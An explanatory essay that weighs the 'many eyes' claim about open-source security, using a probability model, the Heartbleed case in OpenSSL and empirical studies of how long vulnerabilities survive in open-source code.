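# Do many eyes find security flaws? The evidence from open-source software, and what it implies for open-weight AI models and published safety tests

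## What does the many-eyes claim say, and what would test it?

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that people can read. Computers usually run a translated version, which people can read only with great effort. Open-source developers publish the source code of their software, such as the Linux operating system, under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. Makers of closed-source software, such as Microsoft Windows, normally keep the source code private and distribute only the translated version.

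Nearly all software contains mistakes, or bugs. A bug that an attacker could exploit, for instance to read someone else's data or take over a machine, is a vulnerability. Many publicly reported vulnerabilities are listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each one its own identifier. Security people call each entry "a CVE".

The many-eyes claim, also known as Linus's law, is that people find flaws in code sooner when more people can read it. Supporters of open source have long used it to argue that open software is safer than closed software. The same reasoning can apply to AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and to published tests of AI safety.

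An open-source project grows by commits, which are recorded changes to its code. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, usually after someone other than the author has read them, a step called code review. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, which draws on the policies of 25 projects and the archives of six large and successful ones, describes the reviewers as experts who concentrate on changes in their own area. This review covers code as it arrives, so code accepted ten years ago gets no second reading unless someone decides to give it one.

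### Raymond's two wordings

The claim comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay that the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) first presented at a Linux conference and that O'Reilly published in a book in 1999. Raymond wanted to explain why Linux worked at all. Several thousand part-time volunteers were building it over the internet under Linus Torvalds, who in the early days sometimes released more than one version in a day. Raymond had believed that software that complex needed a small group of experts working in isolation, with long gaps between releases.

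Raymond's explanation became famous in its short form, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In the longer form, he wrote that if a project has a large enough base of co-developers and beta-testers (people who try out unfinished versions), "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone."

The short wording's "all bugs" is a stronger claim than the long wording's "almost every problem". The long wording also doesn't mention eyeballs. It concerns people who run a program and work on it, and they need not read it through. Microsoft's security blog post *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"* (2006) made this point and added that nothing in the law restricts it to open source. Microsoft was a competitor with an interest in the matter, but it read Raymond correctly on this point.

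Neither wording mentions security. Raymond's evidence was that Linux machines ran for months or years without a crash, and that his own email program, fetchmail, improved quickly once he had a mailing list of testers, which grew to almost 300 people. He also explained why having many testers would help. Adding programmers to a project normally adds coordination, since N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. People hunting bugs need to talk only to a small core, typically one to three developers, so a project can add hundreds of them with little extra coordination. They also use the program in different ways and bring different tools, which makes it more likely that a given bug will be easy for one of them. In a passage added in September 2000, Raymond argued that a complicated bug often has several symptoms, with several routes leading back from symptom to cause.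 Because nobody can tell beforehand which route is short, he argued, many people trying routes at once will find the cause sooner than a few experts trying them one after another.

Users help expose ordinary bugs by noticing symptoms, such as missing mail or a crash, which lead someone to look for the cause. Many vulnerabilities cause no symptoms until an attacker sends the program an input that no honest user would send. Adding users, the easiest way to enlarge the crowd, therefore does much less to expose these flaws than to expose ordinary bugs. Someone has to search for them deliberately, by reading the code or using techniques such as fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program malformed input until it misbehaves.

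### Four links between open code and safer code

The step from bugs to security came later and was often quick. Microsoft quoted a paper that the security firm TruSecure had written on commission from Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software. According to TruSecure, software "will be more secure when you can inspect the code". Getting from "can inspect" to "more secure" takes four links, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold:

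- Visibility brings scrutiny. Visibility is the fact that outsiders are able to read the code; scrutiny is the effort that competent people actually spend looking for flaws in it.
- Scrutiny finds flaws.
- Maintainers fix the flaws that people find, and the fixes reach users.
- Defenders gain more from the open code than attackers do.

David Wheeler's *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*, a free handbook for programmers, gives much the same conditions. Wheeler thought open source had great potential for security, but wrote that making a program's source code public does not guarantee that it is secure.

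Critics have mostly questioned whether visible code gets scrutinized. In the book chapter *Standing in Front of the Open Source Steamroller*, Robert Glass, a software engineer with more than 45 years' experience, argued that volunteers read the code that interests them and ignore the rest. He also noted that nobody had data on how much of any open-source program people review. Most software, he added, serves businesses and scientists whose staff are not programmers and could not read the code. That leaves operating systems, compilers and similar tools, whose users do program. But programmers mostly read code to adapt the software to their own needs, as John Viega observed in Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*.

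A program's popularity doesn't guarantee that people read its code either. According to curl's *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow*, a page from the project behind a widely used data-transfer tool, few users ever read the code of any project, even a popular one. People adopt a program because others have, and they expect that someone has already vetted it. If that is right, a large user base could even reduce scrutiny, since each user has a reason to leave the reading to others. The standard example of a flaw in unread code is Heartbleed, which remained in a public encryption library for two years. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a Columbia University blog post from the week Heartbleed became known, says that people need to "really look", with automated tools as well as their eyes.

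People who read the code may still miss its security flaws. Most programmers, as the same post noted, have never studied security, and a reader who does not know what a dangerous pattern looks like will pass over it. Computer scientist Fred Schneider, quoted in Wheeler's handbook, saw no reason to believe that the many eyes would find the bugs that matter for security.

Once a flaw is reported, maintainers must triage it, which means checking whether it is real and how serious it is, then write a fix and get it to everyone who runs the code. Wheeler's example of a failure at this stage is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were excellent at finding flaws in the programs they used but did not always report them to the original developers. A flaw could therefore be fixed in OpenBSD but remain everywhere else.

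The balance between defenders and attackers is the hardest link to judge, because both read the same code. Wheeler argued that attackers can manage without source code, by using tools that reconstruct a readable form of a program from its compiled version, whereas defenders usually won't bother to look without the source. The database server InterBase partly supports this. Between 1992 and 1994 its maker, Borland, built in a back door, a hidden way in that gave an outsider control of the database. It stayed there for at least six years while the code was closed. Borland released the source in July 2000, outside developers found the back door in December, and a public warning followed in January 2001. Secrecy had protected users very little, since anyone who printed out the readable text inside the closed program could have spotted the back door. But for about five months after the release,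 attackers could read the source too, and the flaw was still there. Wheeler concluded that a newly opened program often starts out less secure and may become much more secure over some years, though one case cannot show how often that happens.

### The arithmetic of many readers

A simple model makes the middle of the argument more exact. Suppose that each reader of a piece of code notices a certain flaw with probability p. One reader misses it with probability 1 − p. If n people read the code independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

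P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here n is the number of people who read the relevant lines attentively, not the number who use the software or could have read them. p depends on the readers' skill, their tools and the difficulty of the flaw.

| Chance that one reader notices the flaw | 5 readers | 100 readers | 1,000 readers | 10,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
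| 0.01 | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A hundred careful readers would be unusually many for most code. If each has a 1% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one of them will find it about 63% of the time. If each has a 0.01% chance, that falls to about 1%. For the harder flaw, making each reader ten times more likely to spot it helps as much as adding 900 readers.

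The curve has some support outside security. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a closely related model, a Poisson process, to 11 studies in which users or expert evaluators looked for faults in interface designs. The model described the results well. Security flaws may not follow the same pattern, because they probably vary far more in how hard they are to find than interface faults do.

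Glass's second objection was that extra readers soon become less useful. In *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), he classed Linus's law as a fallacy, partly because it lacked evidence and partly because research on reviews had found that only the first two to four reviewers are really useful. Later reviewers find bugs at a much lower rate. In *Open Source Methodology*, Steve McConnell (1999) reported a similar rule of thumb among leading firms, which limited formal inspections to five or six people. He accepted that a crowd can be fast, but not that it is efficient. Two dozen people hunting the same bug for a day use 24 person-days, while one person working on it one day a week for a month uses four.

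Diminishing returns follow from the formula. With p = 0.3, the first reader adds 30 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw and the fifth adds about 7. With p = 0.0001, the hundredth reader adds almost exactly as much as the first, about 0.01 percentage points. Glass's limit therefore fits flaws that a trained reviewer has a fair chance of seeing, for which a handful of good reviewers is enough. Raymond's crowd is useful for hard flaws, but only if it is enormous.

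Data from bug bounty programs, in which organisations pay outsiders for each vulnerability they report, count somewhat against Glass. Across 35 programs in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), the number of vulnerabilities found grew slightly faster than the number of searchers, with an exponent of 1.10, so programs with twice the searchers had about 2.1 times the finds. Each searcher found only a limited number, which suggests that new searchers brought something the earlier ones lacked. The comparison is loose, since a program that draws more searchers may also have more vulnerabilities to find. Bounty hunters also often probe a running service without seeing its source code.

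The model's weak point is its assumption that readers find flaws independently. Suppose that a reader still notices 1% of flaws on average, but half of all flaws are of a type that nobody in the community has learned to recognise. Each reader then has p = 0.02 for the familiar half and p = 0 for the rest. A hundred readers find 87% of the familiar flaws and none of the others, or about 43% overall instead of 63%. Even a million readers would find only 50%. Sharing a method also reduces what readers find. If a hundred readers fall into five groups, and everyone within a group runs the same tool and sees the same things, they find no more than five independent readers would. Their chance of finding a flaw with p = 0.01 drops from 63% to 5%. Raymond's own argument relied on variety among testers, which the short wording leaves out.

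### Why counts of reported flaws mislead

Comparing CVE counts for open and closed programs is a poor test of the claim, because the counts depend on both how many flaws the code contains and how hard people have searched for them. A program with 100 vulnerabilities has ten CVEs if searchers have found a tenth of them. A program with 20 vulnerabilities also has ten if they have found half, even though it is far safer.

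People also change where they look for flaws for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. In the bug bounty data, reports to existing bounty programs fell when new ones opened and drew people away, though nothing suggests that the older software had improved. Glass remarked that attackers tend to find holes wherever they look, and that they like to look where people boast most about security. Flaw counts are an especially ambiguous test of the many-eyes claim because, if the claim is true, opening the source code should at first raise the number of flaws reported. Supporters can therefore take a high count as proof that the many eyes are working, while critics can take it as proof that the code is bad.

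Three other measures address the question more directly. The first is code lifetime, the time from the commit that introduced a vulnerability to the commit that fixed it. If Raymond's claim that many eyes find flaws "quickly" holds, lifetimes should be shorter in code that more people scrutinise. However, the average lifetime leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, and outsiders can rarely calculate it for closed software because they cannot see the commits.

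The detection rate comes from experiments. Researchers give reviewers code containing flaws the researchers already know about, and record what share of the reviewers notice a given flaw, or what share of the flaws one reviewer notices. This comes close to measuring p. But reviewers in an experiment know that someone is watching, and often that there is something to find, so the rate may overstate how often they would notice flaws in ordinary review.

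The overlap between independent searchers' findings gives a hint of how many vulnerabilities in the code remain unreported. The more two searchers' lists overlap, the fewer vulnerabilities are probably left to find. Shared blind spots also distort this measure, because when both searchers miss the same flaws, their lists overlap more and the code looks more secure than it is.

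## How did Heartbleed go unnoticed in public code for two years?

Heartbleed was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, an open-source library that programs use to encrypt traffic over the internet. When a web address begins with "https", OpenSSL often does the encryption on at least one side of the connection. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, cites an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of the popular websites that encrypted their connections. The faulty code was public from December 31, 2011, but OpenSSL's developers did not learn of the mistake until April 2014. Both critics and defenders of the many-eyes claim have cited the case ever since.

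### The missing length check

OpenSSL has a feature called heartbeat, which tests whether a connection is still alive. One computer sends a short message and the other sends the same data back. The message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes for the length of the data, the data itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding.

Suppose an attacker sends one byte of data but states a length of 65,535, the largest number that two bytes can hold. A vulnerable copy of OpenSSL did the following:

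1. It read the stated length and did not compare it with the size of the message that had arrived.
2. It copied 65,535 bytes into the reply, starting at the attacker's one byte and running on through whatever lay next to it in memory.
3. It sent the reply to the attacker.

The neighbouring memory might hold passwords, other people's messages or the server's private key, which would let an attacker impersonate the site. *The Heartbleed Bug*, a website set up by the Finnish security firm Codenomicon, adds that an attacker could repeat the request indefinitely without leaving a trace in the server's logs.

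The repair was a single comparison, which the security researcher Kaminsky (2014) quoted in a blog post that week. OpenSSL now ignores a heartbeat message if

1 + 2 + stated length + 16 > actual length of the message

In the example, the left side comes to 65,554 and the message is 20 bytes long, so OpenSSL drops it.

Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student who worked on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer, wrote the heartbeat code. He later explained that he had "missed validating a variable containing a length", as quoted in Help Net Security's *The effect of the Heartbleed bug on open source projects*. Stephen Henson, one of the project's four core developers, reviewed the change and also missed the error. *Heartbleed*, a set of slides by Sovanto (2014), the Finnish official who helped coordinate the response, lists the commit time as 22:59 UTC on 31 December 2011. OpenSSL 1.0.1, the first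 release to contain the flaw, came out on 14 March 2012. The fix was released on 7 April 2014, 828 days (about 27 months) after the commit.

Someone who knew the library as well as anyone reviewed the code, but nobody else gave it a second careful reading. The team had little time for that. OpenForum Europe counted 11 people on the project, ten of them volunteers. Walden says nobody worked on it full time and puts donations at about $2,000 a year. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, counts one full-time developer and notes that most of the project's income came from contract work. Contracts mainly paid for new features, and the team sometimes turned contracts down. The list of unresolved issues had grown to almost 1,500.

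Help Net Security also quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said the developers reviewed other people's code as well as they could and then, in his words, "you hope others will notice it".

### Who found it, and how

Two teams found Heartbleed independently, within two weeks of each other. By their own accounts, only one team found it by reading the code, which matters to both critics and defenders of the many-eyes claim.

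Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found Heartbleed by reading OpenSSL's source code. According to *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014), he told the podcast Risky Business six months later, in his first interview about the bug, that he had been "doing laborious auditing of OpenSSL", checking the part that handles secure connections line by line. He had started because other researchers had just found serious flaws in two similar pieces of software, Apple's "goto fail" bug in February 2014 and one in the GnuTLS library in March.

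Codenomicon's engineers found the flaw by testing. They were adding a feature called Safeguard to Defensics, a tool the firm sold for sending awkward input to network software. Engineer Antti Karjalainen said in Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug* that he noticed an "unusually large" reply to one of the heartbeat tests. He and a colleague then tried another test, and the server sent back as much of its memory as they had asked for. The firm had a product to promote, but Sovanto's slides give the same account from the government's side. According to the slides, the Finns quickly found the faulty lines once they knew what to look for, and could easily check which open-source operating systems contained them.

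Secondary accounts sometimes blur this difference. *The Fuzzing Files*, a blog from the security-testing vendor ForAllSecure, calls both teams "fuzz testing organizations" and then quotes Mehta on his line-by-line audit. Mehta's audit depended on visible source code, while Codenomicon's method would have worked just as well on a closed program. Neither find came from the loose crowd of users and co-developers that Raymond described in making the many-eyes claim. Mehta worked for Google's security team, and the Codenomicon engineers were improving a commercial product.

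Google knew of the flaw by 21 March, according to Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*, and Codenomicon found it on 3 April. If people had been finding the flaw at a steady rate of about once every 27 months, the chance of another find in the 17 days between 21 March and the public announcement would have been about 2%. That rough figure suggests that scrutiny of such software had risen sharply in early 2014. Sovanto attributed the double discovery to this increased scrutiny, and named the same two bugs that had prompted Mehta's audit.

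Someone may have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources who claimed that the US National Security Agency had known about it. The US government denied this, and Mehta thought it unlikely. Wheeler reports that researchers checked recorded traffic from four large networks and found no Heartbleed attacks before 7 April, though this does not rule out a few targeted ones.

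Mehta reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April. When the Finns sent their own report on 7 April, the developers already suspected that news of the flaw had leaked, and they published the fix that evening. Probing and patching followed quickly. By Sovanto's account, the first probes reached a network of decoy servers, mostly in Finland, about two hours later. The 100 most popular websites had the fix within 48 hours, but less popular sites took longer.

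### Why the tools missed it

Programmers in 2014 checked code with tools as well as by eye, and Wheeler says that many tools routinely examined OpenSSL. Heartbleed was a buffer over-read, a well-known type of mistake in which a program reads past the end of the memory it should be using. Wheeler went through the common methods for finding such flaws and worked out why each would have missed Heartbleed.

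Static analysis tools search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. They take shortcuts to finish in a reasonable time, and OpenSSL's code was so convoluted that the shortcuts failed. Coverity, Klocwork and CodeSonar, three leading commercial products, would all have missed the flaw in normal use. CodeSonar's makers could find it by turning on a slower analysis for the right section of code, but Wheeler didn't count this because it required already knowing where the problem was. The one exception he found was CQual++, a free research tool. An unnamed person at a government laboratory reported, after Heartbleed was discovered, that CQual++ detected it but was difficult to run and interpret.

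Ordinary test suites missed the bug for a different reason. Developers mostly test whether a program handles correct input properly, because users complain when it doesn't. A heartbeat message with a false length never turns up in normal use. Tools that measure test coverage could not help either, because they find existing lines that no test has run, and the flaw was a missing check on the message's length.

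Fuzzers send a program bad input, but in 2014 most of them detected a problem only when the program crashed. Writing past the end of a buffer often causes a crash, but Heartbleed only read past the end, which usually doesn't. A fuzzer could therefore have triggered it thousands of times and recorded nothing unusual. Codenomicon found the bug because its tool checked the program's replies.

By then, programmers already had a tool for catching this kind of error. AddressSanitizer, which Google engineers had released in 2012, makes a program crash as soon as it reads memory it shouldn't. In 2015 Hanno Böck combined it with a fuzzer called american fuzzy lop and found Heartbleed in six hours on modest hardware. He added that the fuzzer probably could not have done this easily in early 2014.

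Heartbleed illustrates the problem of shared blind spots. Crash-detecting fuzzers had almost no chance of noticing it, so a hundred people running them would have found it no sooner than one. Someone who added an address checker such as AddressSanitizer could have found it in an afternoon. Using AddressSanitizer requires recompiling the program from its source code, so public code gave outsiders an advantage here, but it seems that nobody used the tool on the heartbeat code for two years.

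### Zemlin's defence

The simplest reading of the case is that the many-eyes claim is false. OpenSSL was public, important and very widely used, yet a mistake of one missing line lasted 27 months. In *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, Schneier (2014) thought the mistake should have been obvious, and said that none of the thousands of large companies using the code had taken the time to review it after its release.

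Jim Zemlin drew a different conclusion from much the same facts. He ran the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and related projects, and at a conference in February 2015 he asked why damaging flaws were turning up in open-source code if Linus's law was true. He answered that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Kerner, 2015, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*). Raymond had also said, in an interview soon after the disclosure, that for this bug "there weren't any eyeballs". Zemlin had an interest in this answer because his foundation was raising money to pay people to look.

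Kaminsky complained that nobody should have needed three years to notice a flaw with a plain length field in the patch. Either very few competent people read the code, or the flaw was harder to see than it looks now. If Kaminsky was right and each competent reader had, say, a 30% chance of spotting it, ten such readers would all have missed it only about 3% of the time. With a 1% chance each, all ten would have missed it about 90% of the time. Everyone who has called the bug obvious already knew where it was, and nobody kept count of the people who read the heartbeat code and saw nothing wrong.

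As a general defence, though, Zemlin's answer would mean that no flaw could count against the claim, however old, because its age would only prove that nobody had looked. *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015), a reply to Zemlin by the maintainer of curl, goes further. It argues that the law doesn't specify that bugs are found fast, or by whom, and restates it as "eventually, bugs are found". Raymond's short wording does leave out speed, but his long wording includes "quickly". Without that word, no measurement of code lifetimes could contradict the claim.

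The defence that nobody was looking can be tested only if someone measures scrutiny separately from its results, by counting paid developers, reviews, audits or hours of fuzzing. Dirk Hohndel of VMware took a small step towards this when he told Kerner, in *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?*, that the Linux kernel project reviews its code properly. After saying that, he could not easily explain a flaw later found in the kernel by claiming that nobody had been looking.

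A better test is to pay people to examine a neglected project whose code has been public all along. If Zemlin was right, they should soon find many old flaws, including serious ones, and then start to find fewer. If even attentive readers mostly miss security flaws, the paid reviewers should find few, and old flaws should keep surfacing at about the same rate as before.

Passing this test would still not restore the popular version of the many-eyes claim. Zemlin defended the idea that scrutiny finds flaws by conceding that people had not scrutinized the code even though it was public. If companies have to pay people to review code, a closed-source firm can do that too.

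### OpenSSL before and after

The Linux Foundation later ran something close to this test. In April 2014 it launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for open-source projects that the internet depends on. OpenForum Europe reports that 19 companies committed almost $4 million to it. OpenSSL was among the first recipients, and the money paid for two full-time developers and a code audit. Donations paid for two more developers.

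James Walden, a computer scientist at Northern Kentucky University, used OpenSSL's public records to compare the project before and after Heartbleed. By December 2014 it had grown from two main developers to 15 members, four of them working full time. From July 2014, a core team member had to approve every change. That rule alone would not have stopped Heartbleed, because Henson, a core team member, had approved the code that contained it. In 2017 the project began requiring approval from at least two people with commit rights, including one from its management committee.

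Walden estimated the change in activity with a regression discontinuity, a method that fits one straight line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after it, and measures the gap between them:

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

Here y is a monthly measure, such as the number of commits in month t, and c is the cutoff. D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. α is the level just before the cutoff, τ is the sudden jump, β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is the change in trend, and ε is what the lines leave unexplained. With the cutoff at April 2014, commits jumped from about 46 a month to about 169, and the number of monthly contributors rose from about 7 to 21. Of the 554 people who contributed after Heartbleed, 331 made only one commit.

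The code became easier to read as well. Walden compared the code before and after February 2015, when the team began a big clean-up, and found that OpenSSL shrank by 10.8% as developers deleted obsolete parts. The deepest nesting of instructions inside one another fell from 13 levels to 7. The number of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of the program, grew from 42 at the time of Heartbleed to 152 when Walden wrote. He first picked the February date by looking for a jump in the data, then confirmed it from the project's blog. A date picked that way will always show a jump, so the size of these changes is more informative than their statistical significance.

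Tidier code is not necessarily safer, and the numbers of reported vulnerabilities are more direct evidence about Zemlin's defence. Severity here is the average score on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| | Before 2014 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Reported per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity | 5.63 | 5.25 | 4.18 |

The average for the early period is misleadingly low because it covers many years with few reports, and OpenSSL only began to report vulnerabilities in 2002. In the four years before Heartbleed, the rate was 7.0 a year. Reports therefore rose about fourfold from that rate and then fell back to it.

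Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86, including Heartbleed, were in older code that anyone could have read. They were not mostly trivial, since their average severity was only slightly lower than that of vulnerabilities reported earlier. This is largely what Zemlin's defence predicts. When people looked harder, they found more vulnerabilities in three years than had been reported in all the years before.

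Walden noted that the CVE count was a poor guide to the state of OpenSSL, because it was low while the project was neglected and highest while the project was improving fastest.

The decline after 2016 is harder to interpret. The developers may have been running out of old flaws to find, which would fit the drop in severity. Outsiders may also have lost interest and moved on to other software, and Walden had no data on how many hours people spent searching each year. Two outside audits weakly support the first explanation. The 2016 audit, which the initiative paid for, reported four potentially serious bugs, though OpenSSL credits the auditors with finding only one of its published vulnerabilities. The other, published in 2019, found two flaws that could have let an attacker take a server offline, and the team fixed both before release. But auditors would also find few flaws if they overlooked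 the same kinds that earlier readers had missed.

It is also uncertain how much of the burst was due to people reading the code. Only 16 of the vulnerability reports name the technique that found the flaw, and all 16 name fuzzing. Nine of those credit OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects. Better fuzzers, new funding, worldwide publicity and two rival versions of the library, Google's BoringSSL and OpenBSD's LibreSSL, all arrived within a few years of each other. Walden had no comparison project that received only some of these, so he couldn't separate their effects. He hoped to compare OpenSSL with BoringSSL and GnuTLS in later work.

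Heartbleed shows that even public code as important as OpenSSL can fail to attract enough careful readers, but a single case can't show how often this happens. People study Heartbleed because it was a disaster, while flaws that a second reader catches in the first week get little attention. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, estimated that vulnerabilities in open-source projects go undetected for more than four years on average (quoted in Schneier, 2020, *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*). Heartbleed went undetected for a little over half that time, so it was not especially long-lived.

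## How long do vulnerabilities survive in open-source code?

Besides GitHub, several research groups have measured how long vulnerabilities stay in open-source code by tracing fixes back to the commits that introduced the flaws. They all find that a typical vulnerability lasts more than a year, and often several.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most thorough measurements. It covers 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and OpenSSL. Each project had at least 100 CVEs, so security researchers had reason to search all of them. Many eyes should therefore find flaws quickly in these projects if they do so anywhere.

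### Dating a flaw from its fix

A vulnerability's fix is much easier to date than its introduction, because the CVE record or the commit message often identifies the fix. Nobody noticed the mistake when it was made, so researchers work backwards from the fix using git, the program most open-source developers use to record their commits. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

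Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), used this command on 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects. They looked up when each line that a fix deleted or altered had last been changed, and took the most recent date as the date the flaw was introduced. This gives a minimum age, because a flaw would look ten days old if someone had tidied one of those lines ten days before the fix. The method doesn't work when a fix only adds lines, as the fix for a missing check may do, so they excluded the 22.8% of commits that only added lines.

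Alexopoulos and colleagues looked up the lines next to added code as well, and then averaged all the dates instead of taking the latest:

estimated date = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here n is the number of earlier commits the search finds, dᵢ is the date of commit i, and bᵢ is the number of times the search traces a line to it. Suppose a fix on day 1,000 deletes four lines, three from day 0 and one from day 800. Li and Paxson's method dates the flaw to day 800, which gives a lifetime of 200 days, while the weighted average dates it to day 200, which gives 800 days.

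The Darmstadt team tested both methods on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins maintainers or other researchers had already traced by hand. Their true average lifetime was 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's method underestimated this by 347 days, and the weighted-average method overestimated it by 117. Estimates for individual vulnerabilities were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days, but the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. The team therefore reported averages only for groups of at least 20 vulnerabilities. The margin of error is about 395 days either way for a group of 20, and about 176 days for a group of 100.

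All 1,171 test cases came from Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server, so the figures for OpenSSL and the other projects depend on the method working equally well there. The team linked only about half of the projects' 11,959 CVEs to a fix. They did not expect the unlinked CVEs to change the results much, but had no way to check.

### About four years on average

Over all the CVEs, the average lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and the median was 1,078 days. Subtracting the method's 117-day error would still leave the average at about 3.8 years. The projects differed a great deal:

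| Project | Average lifetime (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP (programming language) | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| tcpdump (network monitor) | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| All CVEs | 1,501 | 1,078 |

The lifetimes of all the CVEs together closely follow an exponential curve, except for the oldest 2% or so. On that curve, the share of vulnerabilities still in the code after t days is

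S(t) = e^(−t/1501)

This curve covers only vulnerabilities that people eventually found and fixed. On it, about 61% of them last more than two years (S = e^(−0.486) at 730 days), about 30% more than five, and about 9% more than ten. 58% last longer than Heartbleed's 828 days.

Lifetimes would follow an exponential curve if people had the same chance of finding a flaw each year, however old it was. Here that chance is about 22% a year. In the earlier model of many readers, if people make R independent, attentive readings of the code each year and each has a chance p of exposing the flaw, the average lifetime is roughly 1/(R × p) years. An average of 4.1 years fits 24 readings a year with a 1% chance each, or 2,400 with a 0.01% chance each. We therefore can't tell from lifetimes whether competent readers are scarce or the flaws are hard to see, which is the same question that Heartbleed left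 open.

Alexopoulos and colleagues went further and concluded that people find a project's vulnerabilities in random order, with no kind much harder to find than another. The figures for individual projects fit that less well. Random discovery would give vulnerability lifetimes an exponential distribution, whose median is 69% of its average. In the 11 projects, the median ranges from 77% of the average in Chromium to slightly above the average in tcpdump. Some of the close overall fit probably comes from combining projects with short and long vulnerability lifetimes.

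Other studies do find differences between types of flaw. In Li and Paxson's data, the median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, and 781 days for buffer overflows. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute such gaps to the projects, since some types of flaw are common in projects whose flaws last longer anyway. They found no significant difference between types within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Li and Paxson also found almost no correlation between severity and lifetime (−0.06), so people don't seem to find the worst flaws any sooner.

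Heartbleed lasted less than a third as long as the average OpenSSL vulnerability, and half of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities lasted at least three times as long as Heartbleed. But OpenSSL's average is high partly because people finally searched the code after Heartbleed and found old flaws. If everyone had kept ignoring OpenSSL, its known vulnerabilities would probably have had a shorter average lifetime, and more flaws would have remained undiscovered. AI searches that find decades-old flaws will raise average lifetimes in the same way.

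### Where the clock starts

*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, by Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, covered 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects, far more projects than the Darmstadt study. The vulnerabilities survived a median of 511 days and an average of 948, well below the Darmstadt figures. The choice of projects may explain some of the difference, and the choice of when to start counting also explains some of it.

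Many vulnerabilities build up over several commits. For example, one commit may add a function that doesn't check its input, and a later one may connect that function to the internet. Iannone and colleagues found that an average of 4.7 commits contributed to each vulnerability, and they measured survival from the last one. In 61% of cases, more than one commit contributed, and the first and last were on average 1,520 days apart. Measuring from the first would add about 930 days (61% of 1,520) to the overall average, bringing it to roughly 1,870 days.

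That figure is uncertain because when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 68% of the traced commits had contributed to the vulnerability. Developers often bundle a security fix with unrelated changes, so the tracing also picks up commits that had nothing to do with the flaw. Counting from the last contributing commit is also a fairer test of the many-eyes claim, since nobody can find a vulnerability before it exists. Even by this shorter measure, half of the vulnerabilities lasted about 17 months or more.

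Li and Paxson's figures are lower still, as expected from a method that gives minimum ages. The median lifetime was more than 438 days in half of their projects, and a third of vulnerabilities had lasted over three years. The oldest, in the login system Kerberos, had been there for more than 21 years when developers fixed it in January 2016.

The newest analysis covers only Linux. When Linux developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag that names the commit that introduced it, so researchers don't have to guess the bug's origin from the changed lines. Qu (2026), a researcher at the venture fund Pebblebed, collected 125,183 bugs with such tags and found an average lifetime of 2.1 years. The median was 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*, and developers fixed 86.5% of the bugs within five years. The longest-lived bug, a buffer overflow,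 lasted 20.7 years. It may be older, because the git records begin in April 2005 and Qu's data end in January 2026, so no measured lifetime could be much longer.

| Study | What it counted | Where the clock starts | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 vulnerabilities, 682 projects | Latest change to the lines that the fix altered | 438 days (median of project medians) | not given |
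| Iannone and colleagues | 3,663 vulnerabilities, 1,096 projects | Last contributing commit | 511 days | 948 days |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,914 vulnerabilities, 11 projects | Weighted average of commit dates | 1,078 days | 1,501 days |
| Qu | 125,183 bugs of all kinds, Linux only | Commit named in the fix | 0.7 years | 2.1 years |

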